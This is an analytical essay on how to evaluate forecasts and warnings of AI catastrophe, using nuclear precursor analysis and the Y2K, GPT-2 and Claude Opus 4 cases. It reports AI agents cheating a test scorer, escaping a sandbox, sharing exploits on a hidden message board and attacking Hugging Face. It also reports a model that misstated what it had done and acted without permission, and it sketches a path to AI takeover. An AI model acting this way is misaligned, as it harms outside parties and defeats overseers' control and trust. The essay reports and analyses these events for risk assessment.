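Some of the most alarmed forecasters did well. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automating AI research leads to a dangerous surge in AI abilities. The group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of its staff came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in the 2025 survey. That list includes only staff who agreed to be named, and all three did worst on a question where they overestimated the pace of progress. The group also graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. OpenAI's revenue was about $20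 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. These results count against the idea that people fear AI because they are bad at forecasting it, but they are not evidence about the later part of the scenario, where the danger comes.

Some forecasts made in 2026 already look too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked a panel in April and May to predict the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than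 four-fifths of the increase that the median expert expected by December had happened within three weeks.

### Weighting experts by seed questions

The decision theorist Roger Cooke devised a more formal way to apply experts' test scores to questions without answers. Analysts have used it for risks such as volcanic eruptions and nuclear accidents. They begin by asking experts seed questions, whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn but the experts don't know. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, intended as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. Over many questions, 5% of the true answers will fall below a well-calibrated expert's low value, 45% between the low and middle values, 45% between the middle and high values, and 5% above the high value.

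The analyst compares those shares, p, with the shares that actually occurred, s, over N seed questions:

D = 2N × sum of s × ln(s / p)

The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance. A higher score is better, unlike on Hart's measure. A separate information score is higher for narrower ranges. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score falls below a cutoff. This invented example has 20 seed questions, so the ideal counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1.

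| Expert | Answers in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 10, 8, 1 | 0.97 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| B | 3, 8, 8, 1 | 0.42 | 2.0 | 0.84 |
| C | 4, 6, 5, 5 | 0.0009 | 2.5 | 0 |

Expert C gave the narrowest ranges, but nine of the 20 answers fell outside them, so C gets no weight. A gets 54% of the weight and B gets 46%. If A puts the chance of some accident at 1% and B puts it at 5%, the combined estimate is just under 3%.

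The weights are useful only to the extent that the seed questions resemble the real one. Seed questions for a volcano can come from the same volcano's earlier behaviour, but those for an AI catastrophe would have to be about things like test scores and company revenues. An expert could know all about those without knowing whether people would lose control of a powerful system. If 20 seed questions all depended on the speed of AI progress, they would also provide far less evidence of an expert's accuracy than 20 independent ones. Accuracy in the 2022 tournament was nearly unrelated to views on extinction, so weighting its participants by their short-run scores would probably have changed the combined estimate little.

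### Predicting other forecasters

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to score forecasts without a known answer. An organiser recruits forecasters with strong records, divides them into two teams that cannot communicate, and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. The scores are ready in days, even for a question about the next century.

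If forecasters win by giving the same answer as each other, they could all agree on a lazy one. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next hundred years, and they win only if their answers match. They could all say zero, or all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious work. In each case, nobody gains by being the only one to change their answer. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does the serious work, and expect anyone who does it to reach the same answer, their best chance of matching is to do it too.

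Karger and colleagues also give a model in which a forecaster cares about both the truth and the prize:

payoff = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − m)² − cost of effort

Here f is the forecast, θ the true value and m the average of everyone's forecasts. The weights α and π measure how much the forecaster cares about truth and about the prize. The best forecast is a weighted average of what the forecaster believes and what they expect others to say. If everyone's information is unbiased, the two are the same, so the best forecast is the honest one. But if a forecaster believes that a risk is 5%, expects the others to say 1%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth, their best forecast is 2%.

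The proposed remedy is to recruit people with track records so good that nobody expects them to be biased. This is hard to do for AI extinction, where each camp suspects the other of bias. Forecasters also have reason to ignore private information if the other team won't have it. Large teams help because someone on the other team is more likely to find the same information. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that they all miss it is about 0.5%. Friends on opposite teams could also collude, so the organisers recommend anonymity.

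Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 members of the public, who forecast things such as oil prices and Covid cases less than a month ahead. One group expected prizes for matching the outcome, another expected them for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third expected them to be awarded at random. The scores are median errors, measured in standard deviations from the third group's average, so lower is better.

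| Basis of the prize | Error of the middle estimate | Error over five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Matching the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |

On the middle estimate, reciprocal scoring did as well as ordinary scoring. It did slightly worse over all five percentiles, though that measure sums each percentile's squared distance from the outcome and so favours people who give very narrow ranges. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) notes another limit, which is that participants were predicting a more skilled group and so had more reason to be truthful than if they had been predicting their equals.

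Reciprocal scoring can't detect a mistake that everyone shares, because forecasters who make the same error still match one another. It may also reward familiarity with the other forecasters. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters overall. The five AI experts with the best scores put it at 0.24%, compared with 3% for AI experts overall. These lower figures may not support the sceptics, because Hadshar reports that superforecasters outscored experts only by being better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who had spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the published medians now give future participants an easy number to copy.

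### Checking for contradictions

A critic can check some forecasts for consistency without waiting for events or consulting other people. Extinction by 2050 cannot be more likely than extinction by 2100, and extinction cannot be more likely than a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. Someone whose forecasts break such a rule would accept a combination of bets that is certain to lose money. Suppose a man gives a catastrophe a 5% chance by 2050 but only a 3% chance by 2100. He should be willing to buy a ticket for $5 that pays $100 if the catastrophe happens by 2050, and to sell a ticket for $3 that pays $100 if it happens by 2100. If he does both, he loses $2 if the catastrophe happens by 2050 or doesn't happen by 2100, and $102 if it happens in between.

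Forecasters give logically impossible answers often enough to matter. Karger and colleagues excluded 72 of their 1,479 original participants for giving such answers to at least two questions, for example by putting their 25th percentile above their 50th.

Conditional forecasts allow a less obvious check:

P(AI extinction by 2100) ≥ P(AGI by 2070) × P(AI extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070)

AGI here means the labour-replacing AI in the survey after the tournament. A superforecaster who shared that group's median estimates of the risk, 0.225% overall and 1% given AGI, could not consistently put the chance of AGI by 2070 above 22.5%. For an expert who shared the experts' medians, 2% and 6%, the limit is 33%. If either forecaster thought AGI by 2070 more likely than not, they would have to change at least one of their three estimates.

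The check works only on one person's answers, because group medians can be inconsistent even when each person's answers are consistent. The superforecasters' medians for extinction by 2100 from AI, nuclear war, disease and natural causes add up to about 0.47%, yet their median for extinction from all causes was 1%. Causes outside those four could explain the difference, but so could the use of medians. If three people each give 3% to a different danger and zero to the other two, the median for every danger is zero, but the median total is 3%.

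Estimates of very small probabilities may depend on how the question is asked. A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute announcement cites a survey in which members of the public gave extinction risks about a million times lower when they answered in odds rather than percentages. An institute employee replied that superforecasters and experts were probably less affected. That is likely, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still change an estimate by a factor of a thousand. Morris says the institute plans to test whether skilled forecasters can compare tiny probabilities without contradicting themselves.

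Passing every such test shows only that a person's beliefs are consistent with each other. Someone who thinks AI cannot do harm, and assigns zero probability to every harm they are asked about, will never contradict themselves.

### Whether policy should use extinction probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these methods makes AI extinction forecasts reliable enough for governments to use. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a theory, or personal judgment. Car insurers use past cases, but nothing resembling AI extinction has happened. Astronomers can use theory to estimate the risk from giant asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable model of technology and politics. That leaves personal judgment, and in the 2022 tournament the high end of the experts' range (12%) was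 at least 100 times the low end of the superforecasters'.

They also say that a track record can't show whose judgment to trust. They imagine two forecasters, F, who always states the true probability, and G, who does the same but never goes below 1%. A critic would need around a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, to be 95% sure that F would outscore G. They conclude that a habit of overestimating rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

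Those numbers depend on the set-up, in which F and G forecast different events and follow the same rule on 99% of questions. If they forecast the same events and the critic scored only those to which G gave 1%, about 1,000 forecasts would be enough under either score. Detecting a forecaster who gives 1% to one-in-a-million events would take fewer, because 300 such forecasts without an event would be grounds for rejecting the 1%. But nobody has made 300 unrelated forecasts of AI catastrophes that have resolved. A critic would have to use other kinds of rare events and assume that skill at forecasting them carries over to AI catastrophes, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right about extinction, though they overstate the general problem.

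They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Another, weaker reason they give is that the logarithmic score penalizes underestimates so severely that an unsure forecaster should report the high end of their range. The score actually rewards reporting the average, as they acknowledge in a note. A forecaster who thinks 0.01% and 10% equally plausible should say about 5%, which is what their uncertainty implies.

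Their main concern is legitimacy. A government that restricts people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes them a justification that reasonable people can accept, and a guess is not one. They would instead use forecasts of nearer milestones and adopt policies that help even if the risk is negligible.

One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in their claim that restricting AI would increase it, and that policies should also make sense if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the burden of proof is on whoever wants the restrictions. That is a political principle, and someone who thinks a government's first duty is to protect lives could put the burden on the developers. According to Morris, some supporters of the precautionary principle go further and argue that if forecasters can't tell a 0.000001%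 risk from a 0.001% risk, governments should treat the smaller as if it were the larger.

Avoiding numbers is also harder than it sounds, because a word like "negligible" implies a probability without stating it. When the head of a US agency called herself an optimist for putting the chance of doom at 15%, Narayanan and Kapoor objected that this was about a thousand times too high for an optimist. Their objection implies a limit of about 0.015%.

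How much the unreliability matters depends on the policy. If a precaution costs C and would cut the risk of a harm H by a fraction r, it is worthwhile if the probability of the harm exceeds C / (r × H). For example, if the harm is $100 trillion and a $10 billion precaution would halve the risk, the precaution is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.02%. A superforecaster who puts the risk at 0.38% and an expert who puts it at 3% should therefore both support it. Consistent with this, both groups gave AI the largest share when asked in the tournament's surveys how to divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the various threats to humanity.

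A pause in AI development that cost $1 trillion and halved the risk would be worthwhile only if the risk were above 2%. The expert should then support the pause and the superforecaster should oppose it, and a government can't use any existing score to decide which of them to believe. The formula can't settle the matter by itself either, because its result depends on the value chosen for H. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that some people count all the lives that extinction would prevent as an almost unlimited loss. With H that large, even a one-in-a-billion risk would justify nearly any restriction.

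## Near misses and small incidents as evidence

A catastrophe that has never happened may still begin with events that happen fairly often. An assessor who can count those events only has to estimate the steps that would follow them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has done this for reactors since 1979, when it began its Accident Sequence Precursor program shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. A precursor is an event that could have led to core damage, the overheating and melting of a reactor's fuel, if more had gone wrong. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the program's main aim is to estimate the risk from all American plants together, not from any one plant.

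### Counting the steps before an accident

The method multiplies probabilities along the path to an accident:

P(accident) = P(first step) × P(second step, given the first) × P(third step, given the first two)

Suppose 100 reactors run for ten years, or 1,000 reactor-years, and lose their outside power supply 20 times in all. A plant then depends on its emergency generators. Tests suggest that all of a plant's generators fail together one time in 500, and that operators would then fail to restore power in time one time in ten. The estimated rate of core damage is:

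20/1,000 × 1/500 × 1/10 = 1 in 250,000 per reactor-year

By the rule of three, supporting a rate this low from accident-free operation alone would take 750,000 reactor-years.

The NRC scores each event separately by the probability that it would have ended in core damage, given the equipment that had already failed. If a plant discovers broken equipment before needing it, the score is the extra probability of core damage while the equipment was out of action. Anything that scores at least one in a million is a precursor. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) says that NRC staff reviewed 165 event reports from 2024, dismissed 141 at the first screening and analysed the other 24. Nine of those were precursors, and a tenth came from an inspection finding. One of the ten, a loss of outside power at a Texas reactor, scored four in a million.

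Adding up the scores and dividing by the number of reactor-years gives an estimated accident rate. In the invented example, each loss of power scores 1 in 5,000, so 20 of them again give a rate of 1 in 250,000 per reactor-year. But if every generator failed in one of the 20 cases and the operators restored power just in time, that event would score 1 in 10, and the estimated rate would rise to about 1 in 10,000.

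Real totals also depend on a few bad events. The NRC counted 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and two of them account for about 65% of the total risk. Hunter reports no significant trend in that total over the decade, but with so much of it coming from two events, a real change could easily go unnoticed.

The sum also tends to be too high. A power loss in which the generators start still adds 1 in 5,000 to the sum, because they might not have started, and a rare failure to start adds 1 in 10 as well. In the example, the estimate would average twice the true rate even if every probability were correct.

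A longer record allows a rough check of the scores against actual accidents. *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, from the advocacy group the Union of Concerned Scientists, gives counts for 1969 to 2005. Of 63,005 events and conditions, 262 were precursors, and three scored above 1 in 10. The expected number of core-damage accidents is 0.36 if every precursor is given its lowest possible score and 3.6 if every one is given its highest. The United States had one, at Three Mile Island. The check is partly circular because the program's analysts scored that accident too.

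Real events can also reveal failures that occur together. Wortman and colleagues warned that reactor calculations can miss such failures. In 1993, for example, a generator and a cooling pump failed at the same Texas plant while another generator was out of service for maintenance.

### How people read a near miss

Precursor analysis treats a narrow escape as evidence of danger. Without it, people often treat the escape as evidence of safety. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a failure, or a near miss in which only chance prevented failure. Participants rated the near-miss manager much like the successful one, and rated both differently from the one whose mission failed. This goes beyond ordinary outcome bias because the near miss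 contained a warning about the manager's decisions, which participants largely ignored.

A second experiment tested whether near misses also affect people's own choices. Dillon and Tinsley gave all participants the same data on failures and gave one group an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. That group made riskier choices. They argue that near misses lower the risk people feel without changing the risk they would calculate. A participant who doubted the data could reasonably have treated the near misses as weak evidence of safety. But in related experiments on hurricanes, Dillon and Tinsley varied the stated probability of damage and still found a strong near-miss effect.

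How people respond to a near miss also depends on how it is described. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people underestimate later dangers when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but take more precautions when they see it as a disaster that almost happened.

### When a near miss should raise the estimate

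A near miss can be evidence of both higher and lower risk. It suggests that dangerous events begin more often than people thought, but if a safeguard stopped the event, it also suggests that the safeguard works.

Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that its AI models will try to break out in 1 test in 10 or in 1 test in 1,000. It also thinks it equally likely that its containment stops 99% of attempts or only half of them. The table shows how its estimate should change after the first test.

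| What happens in the first test | Chance of a breakout in the next test |
|---|---|
| (Estimate before the first test) | 1.3% |
| A model tries to break out and the containment stops it | 1.7% |
| A model starts to try, but its run ends before it reaches the containment | 2.5% |

An attempt is 100 times as likely if attempts are common as if they are rare, while the containment's success is only about twice as likely if the containment is good as if it is poor. On balance, the near miss is therefore evidence of higher risk. If the attempt stopped only because the model's run ended, the containment was never tested, so the incident isn't evidence that it works.

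The result is different if the developer already knew that models try to break out in 1 test in 10. Another attempt doesn't change that rate, and one success for the containment lowers the estimated risk from about 2.5% to 1.7%. A near miss is reassuring when the danger was already known and the developer was unsure whether the safeguard would hold.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps on its own. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks began using an unauthorised message board to share ways to cheat.

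OpenAI invited two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. Most were looking for details of the automated scorer so they could fool it. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The agents obtained some private data and code from Hugging Face, but OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

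Two published assessments had covered related risks. One, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), concluded that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust. METR expected this to change substantially within months. The attack fits METR's conclusion fairly well, although OpenAI had launched these agents itself and nobody had approved their activities.

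The other assessment was OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on July 9, a day after agents in the test had reached the internet. OpenAI wrote that Sol had been unable to carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets without human help. The attack shows that this finding was a poor guide to the danger inside the company. It doesn't directly contradict the finding, because a different model carried out most of the attack and hundreds of agents pooled their discoveries. When it announced Sol, OpenAI had warned that test thresholds cannot capture every way a model may be used.

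### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI's technical report lists several earlier events that a precursor program would have scored. By May 26, agents in training had used a message board to help one another reach the internet without permission. On the same day, other agents used strangers' exposed credentials to create a page on Hugging Face. In late June, agents took control of an internal service. A security alert on June 27 led staff to the message board, but OpenAI's on-call responders advised that the test did not need to stop. The service crashed on July 4. OpenAI found the takeover the next day, fixed the flaws it knew of and resumed testing on July 7.

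OpenAI reconstructed part of this history only afterwards, so a critic should not assume anyone saw all of it at the time. But an internal team had noticed the message board and the internet access in late May, and the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand the board's significance. The failure to pass on what the team knew would have been a fault even if the agents had never reached Hugging Face. In OpenAI's defence, it repaired the service before restarting, and the agents then exploited a different, previously unknown flaw. After two months of such incidents, though, OpenAI had reason to allow for unknown flaws.

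OpenAI has described the lapse inconsistently. It wrote in its summary that, with hindsight, some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report, published the same day, it wrote "could" instead of "should". The commentator Zvi (2026) complained in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the technical report showed little self-reflection about decision-making and safety culture.

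OpenAI also says that its monitoring system, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach if it had been running on these tests. But that claim is about the system as it was after the attack, when OpenAI had already used its knowledge of the incident to make its monitors better at finding this behaviour in old records. The claim may therefore overstate how well the system would have worked at the time.

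### Outlier or warning

Whether the attack should raise estimates of catastrophic risk depends partly on why it went no further. Wijk and colleagues attribute the fall in activity to many agents' runs ending and to the lack of useful information about the scorer. OpenAI's safeguards do not seem to have been the main reason. Its own alert came on July 19, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. The agents' narrow aim may have limited the damage, and some agents refused to take part. If future models are similar in these ways, that is a reason for a lower estimate. But the investigation's agreed scope did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

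OpenAI called the attack both a "warning shot" and an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents off course. Both descriptions can be true, but the second is hard to accept if "outlier" means that these conditions were rare. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be exploited in the intended way, and agents had set up message boards before. OpenAI has better evidence that its products are safer than the models in the test. In a later evaluation, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. The attack is therefore better evidence about tests inside AI companies than about ordinary use of ChatGPT.

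Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, drew a much more alarming conclusion in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). Compared with the cheating known six months earlier, Cotra wrote, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover, and it might be the last warning this clear. One reader replied that most means of taking over, such as weapons or robots, would not be available within six months. Cotra's narrower forecast for that period was that agents would probably become able to maintain a hidden deployment inside an AI company.

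Cotra's "50%" measures distance along a path, not probability. The essay's path from here has roughly five more steps:

- Agents establish a hidden deployment.
- They compromise the systems meant to detect it.
- They bring newer models over to their side.
- The company hands more of its work to those models.
- Governments and armies come to depend on them.

If each of the five steps has a 90% chance of following the one before, the whole path has a 59% chance. At 50% per step, the chance is 3%, and at 10% it is 1 in 100,000. The attack is some evidence about the first step, but people who disagree about the later ones can accept every finding of the investigation and still give estimates for the whole path that differ by a factor of thousands. Reactor analysts have an advantage here because they can test parts such as generators and pumps.

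The three investigators had only six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they would study and could redact non-public information. There was so much data that they had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, for much of the analysis, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They still praised OpenAI's openness and called the exercise an excellent precedent. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called the terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted outsiders to have the access that transport accident investigators get.

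### The missing denominator

The first factor in a precursor calculation is a rate, which requires counting opportunities as well as incidents. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls the lack of opportunity counts the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. If reported AI harms double in a year, the increase alone does not show whether systems are failing more often, people are using them more, or detection or reporting has improved.

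Driverless cars are an exception, because regulators can divide crashes by miles driven. Santoro describes three possible denominators for medicine, which are the number of AI outputs, the number of clinical decisions that use an AI system, and the number of patient visits during which one is running. The same ten injuries would give a much lower rate per output than per visit, since one hospital stay can produce hundreds of outputs.

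The share of agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face also depends on which agents are counted. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the test. If there were 20,000, 3.5% of them joined the attack, and if there were 50,000, 1.4% did. The share was 58% among the 1,200 that used the message board, and over 90% among the 533 active on the board during the attack. The lowest figures describe how often an agent in such a test ends up attacking someone, and the highest describes what agents do once they have found others already doing it.

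None of these percentages measures how often such attacks occur. The 700 agents influenced one another through a shared board, so they count as one event when estimating frequency, and the right denominator is the number of comparable tests and training runs. The investigation did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. METR has since asked for the ability to search training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

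Anthropic and Meta made similar disclosures after OpenAI's, as ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* notes. Anthropic found its own only when events at OpenAI prompted it to search old records, so the disclosures don't mean that such incidents became more common in the summer of 2026. The NRC can calculate accident rates because it knows how long every American reactor has run. To copy this method, an AI regulator would have to collect the number of test runs from every developer, including those with no incidents to report.

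## Judging a warning after precautions were taken

People who warn of a harm usually hope that somebody will prevent it. If somebody does, the warning can look mistaken afterwards, because nothing happened. Judging it fairly requires two probabilities:

p₀ = P(harm if nobody takes the precaution)

p₁ = P(harm if somebody does)

The warning is a claim about p₀, the probability of the event without the precaution. Once the precaution is in place, the outcome depends on p₁, the probability with it, and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

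Suppose critics warn that criminals will use a new AI model to break into banks, and the developer adds a filter that blocks requests for help with hacking. A year passes without a break-in. The table gives three explanations, which a reader considered equally likely when the year began.

| Explanation | p₀ | p₁ | Chance of a quiet year with the filter | Probability after a quiet year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
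| The danger was never real | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 37% |
| The danger was real and the filter worked | 30% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 37% |
| The danger was real, the filter was useless and luck held | 30% | 30% | 70% | 26% |

More quiet years would be further evidence that the filter isn't useless. But they can't help the reader choose between the first two explanations, because quiet years are equally likely under both when the filter is in place. That choice requires evidence about p₀, which has to come from places, times or tests without the filter.

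### The year-2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would read 2000 as 1900. The research firm IDC estimated that governments and companies spent roughly $300 billion on repairs, and the new year brought only scattered failures. One of the worst was in Sheffield, England, where a hospital computer miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong Down's syndrome screening results. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked, while others thought the danger had been a myth.

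Countries and organizations that did little to prepare give partial evidence about p₀. Italy, Russia and South Korea spent far less than the United States and also had few problems. In the United States, only 28% of schools had their critical systems ready by September 1999, and about 1.5 million small businesses had done nothing, yet neither group suffered much. The economist John Quiggin has used such cases to argue that most of the money was wasted and that many organizations could have waited and fixed whatever broke.

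The comparison is good evidence against predictions of chaos wherever programs went unrepaired. It also suggests that p₀ was low for schools and small firms. It is much weaker evidence about a large bank, because the places that spent little tended to rely less on computers, or to use newer machines and standard software. A bank with millions of lines of old code had more reason to spend. The places that spent little also benefited from other people's spending, since software makers sent the same corrected versions to customers who had never worried about the date.

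Banks could get better evidence by setting the clock forward on a copy of an unrepaired system and watching what it did. This test shows directly whether a program would have failed, but not how much damage the failure would have caused, because staff might have repaired the program within hours.

### Three precautions by AI companies

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continued any text a user gave it, and withheld the largest version. The company was concerned that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It first released a version less than a tenth of the size, then two larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. OpenAI gave no probability of harm. It called the decision to withhold the model an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

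Because the precaution was temporary, later evidence is relevant to p₀. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far, and the full model did not become known for producing a lot of fake news after its release. So GPT-2 was probably not very dangerous by late 2019. It might have been somewhat more dangerous in February, before researchers had spent nine months building ways to detect its output. The delay also achieved less than planned, since two recent Brown University graduates published their own copy of the full-size model in August. In later years, people used much stronger models to produce large amounts of spam, which shows that OpenAI had identified a real type of harm, but not that GPT-2 would have caused it.

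Anthropic made a more limited claim when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It said it could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model could do this. The company released the model under stricter safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, adding filters that block a narrow class of dangerous exchanges and tightening security against theft of the model.

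A claim that a risk can't be ruled out is about the evidence available at the time. Even if later tests proved Opus 4 harmless, Anthropic could still have been right to say in May 2025 that it did not know. Whether the safeguards were needed is a separate question, and the lack of a biological attack is almost no evidence either way, since such attacks were rare before AI. Better evidence would come from trials in which volunteers plan a weapon on paper with and without an unfiltered model, or from records of what the filters blocked. Constantin reported that Anthropic ran contractor chats without its bioweapon filters. Those chats also provide some evidence, but it is limited because people hired to test or train a model are unlikely to use it as terrorists would.

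In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to launch its model GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. According to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it pushed ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes Jain as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

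Beaumont called this a delay, while Zeff wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release and would work on safer future models instead. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to check the decision later, because the public eventually gets to use a delayed model, as it did with GPT-2, but never a cancelled one. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* (2026), Andrea Baronchelli compared releasing the model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and added that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez, also quoted there, welcomed the halt but wanted independent oversight of how companies make such decisions.

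OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If it does no damage, that will be weak evidence about GPT-6.1, because it is a different model with what OpenAI calls its strongest safeguards yet. The test results are more informative. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's finding that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Leaving them out is also a lapse in honesty about its work, yet OpenAI released the model, though GPT-6.1 may have been far worse. A critic would need all three models' scores on the same tests to find out whether OpenAI held GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra to the same standard.

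### Whether past false alarms discredit new warnings

GPT-2 is a natural first exhibit for people who argue that AI warnings have a record of being wrong and that new ones therefore deserve less trust. Opponents of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, made a version of this argument. As the writer Scott Alexander summarizes it in Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* (2024), safety advocates had worried about models trained with 10²³ computing operations, and then about models trained with 10²⁴. Both turned out to be safe, and now the advocates were worried about 10²⁵. (The bill's threshold was actually 10²⁶, which makes no difference to the argument.)

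Alexander replies with a story about a patient who wants to take an experimental drug. The doctor warns that nobody knows whether 100 mg is safe. The patient takes it and is fine, and the same happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. By then the patient thinks the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor had said only that 100 mg might kill, and a warning that harm is possible isn't proved wrong when the harm doesn't happen.

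The absence of a disaster is strong evidence against a warner only if they gave it a high probability. In Alexander's example, one theory is that each new type of American weapon sent to Ukraine has a 2% chance of provoking a Russian nuclear strike, and another is that the chance is zero. Three deliveries without a strike lower the first theory's probability only from 50% to 48.5%. If its estimate had been 90% each time, the odds against it would now be 1,000 to 1. The opponents' argument is therefore strong against people who were nearly certain of disaster and very weak against people who thought it unlikely but worth checking for.

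But the patient did learn something from the safe doses. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the drug is harmless at any dose, and otherwise the lethal dose is equally likely to be any of ten steps. The first step then has a 5% chance of being lethal. After five safe steps, the chance that the drug is harmless has risen from 50% to 67%, so the patient is right to be more optimistic about the drug. Yet the chance that the sixth step is lethal is 6.7% (5/75), up from 5% for the first. The sceptics and the doctor can both be right, because they mean different probabilities.

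The reply depends on the danger growing with each step. Alexander accepts this and gives a counterexample of a woman who announces before every election that the Republicans will end democracy if they win. The danger she describes doesn't grow from one election to the next, so people should trust her less after each wrong prediction, and much less if she claimed to be nearly sure. For AI, Alexander argues that it would be surprising if systems in 2500 still could not hack important targets or help terrorists. That is hard to dispute after the attack on Hugging Face. A sceptic could still deny that human extinction becomes likely at some level of AI ability, and would then treat repeated predictions of extinction more like the woman's.

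The record of failed predictions of AI danger is also in dispute. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one reader asked for a link to such a prediction, or at least the name of somebody who had made one, and another did not know where to find any. Anyone who compiles a list should leave out the warnings that people heeded. The doctor's warnings are easy to check because the patient ignored them all.

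### Whether people stop listening

People may stop responding to warnings after false alarms, even if the false alarms are no reason to distrust a careful warner. Weather researchers have studied this most, because forecasters issue so many warnings. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms.

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had 354 students decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000, and not salting cost $5,000 if the roads froze, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. A computer aid advised the students, and its threshold for recommending salt differed between groups. The roads froze on 18 of the 60 nights.

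| Aid advises salting at a chance of | Times it advised salting | False alarms | Freezes missed | Cost of always following it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | $56,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | $55,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | $60,000 |
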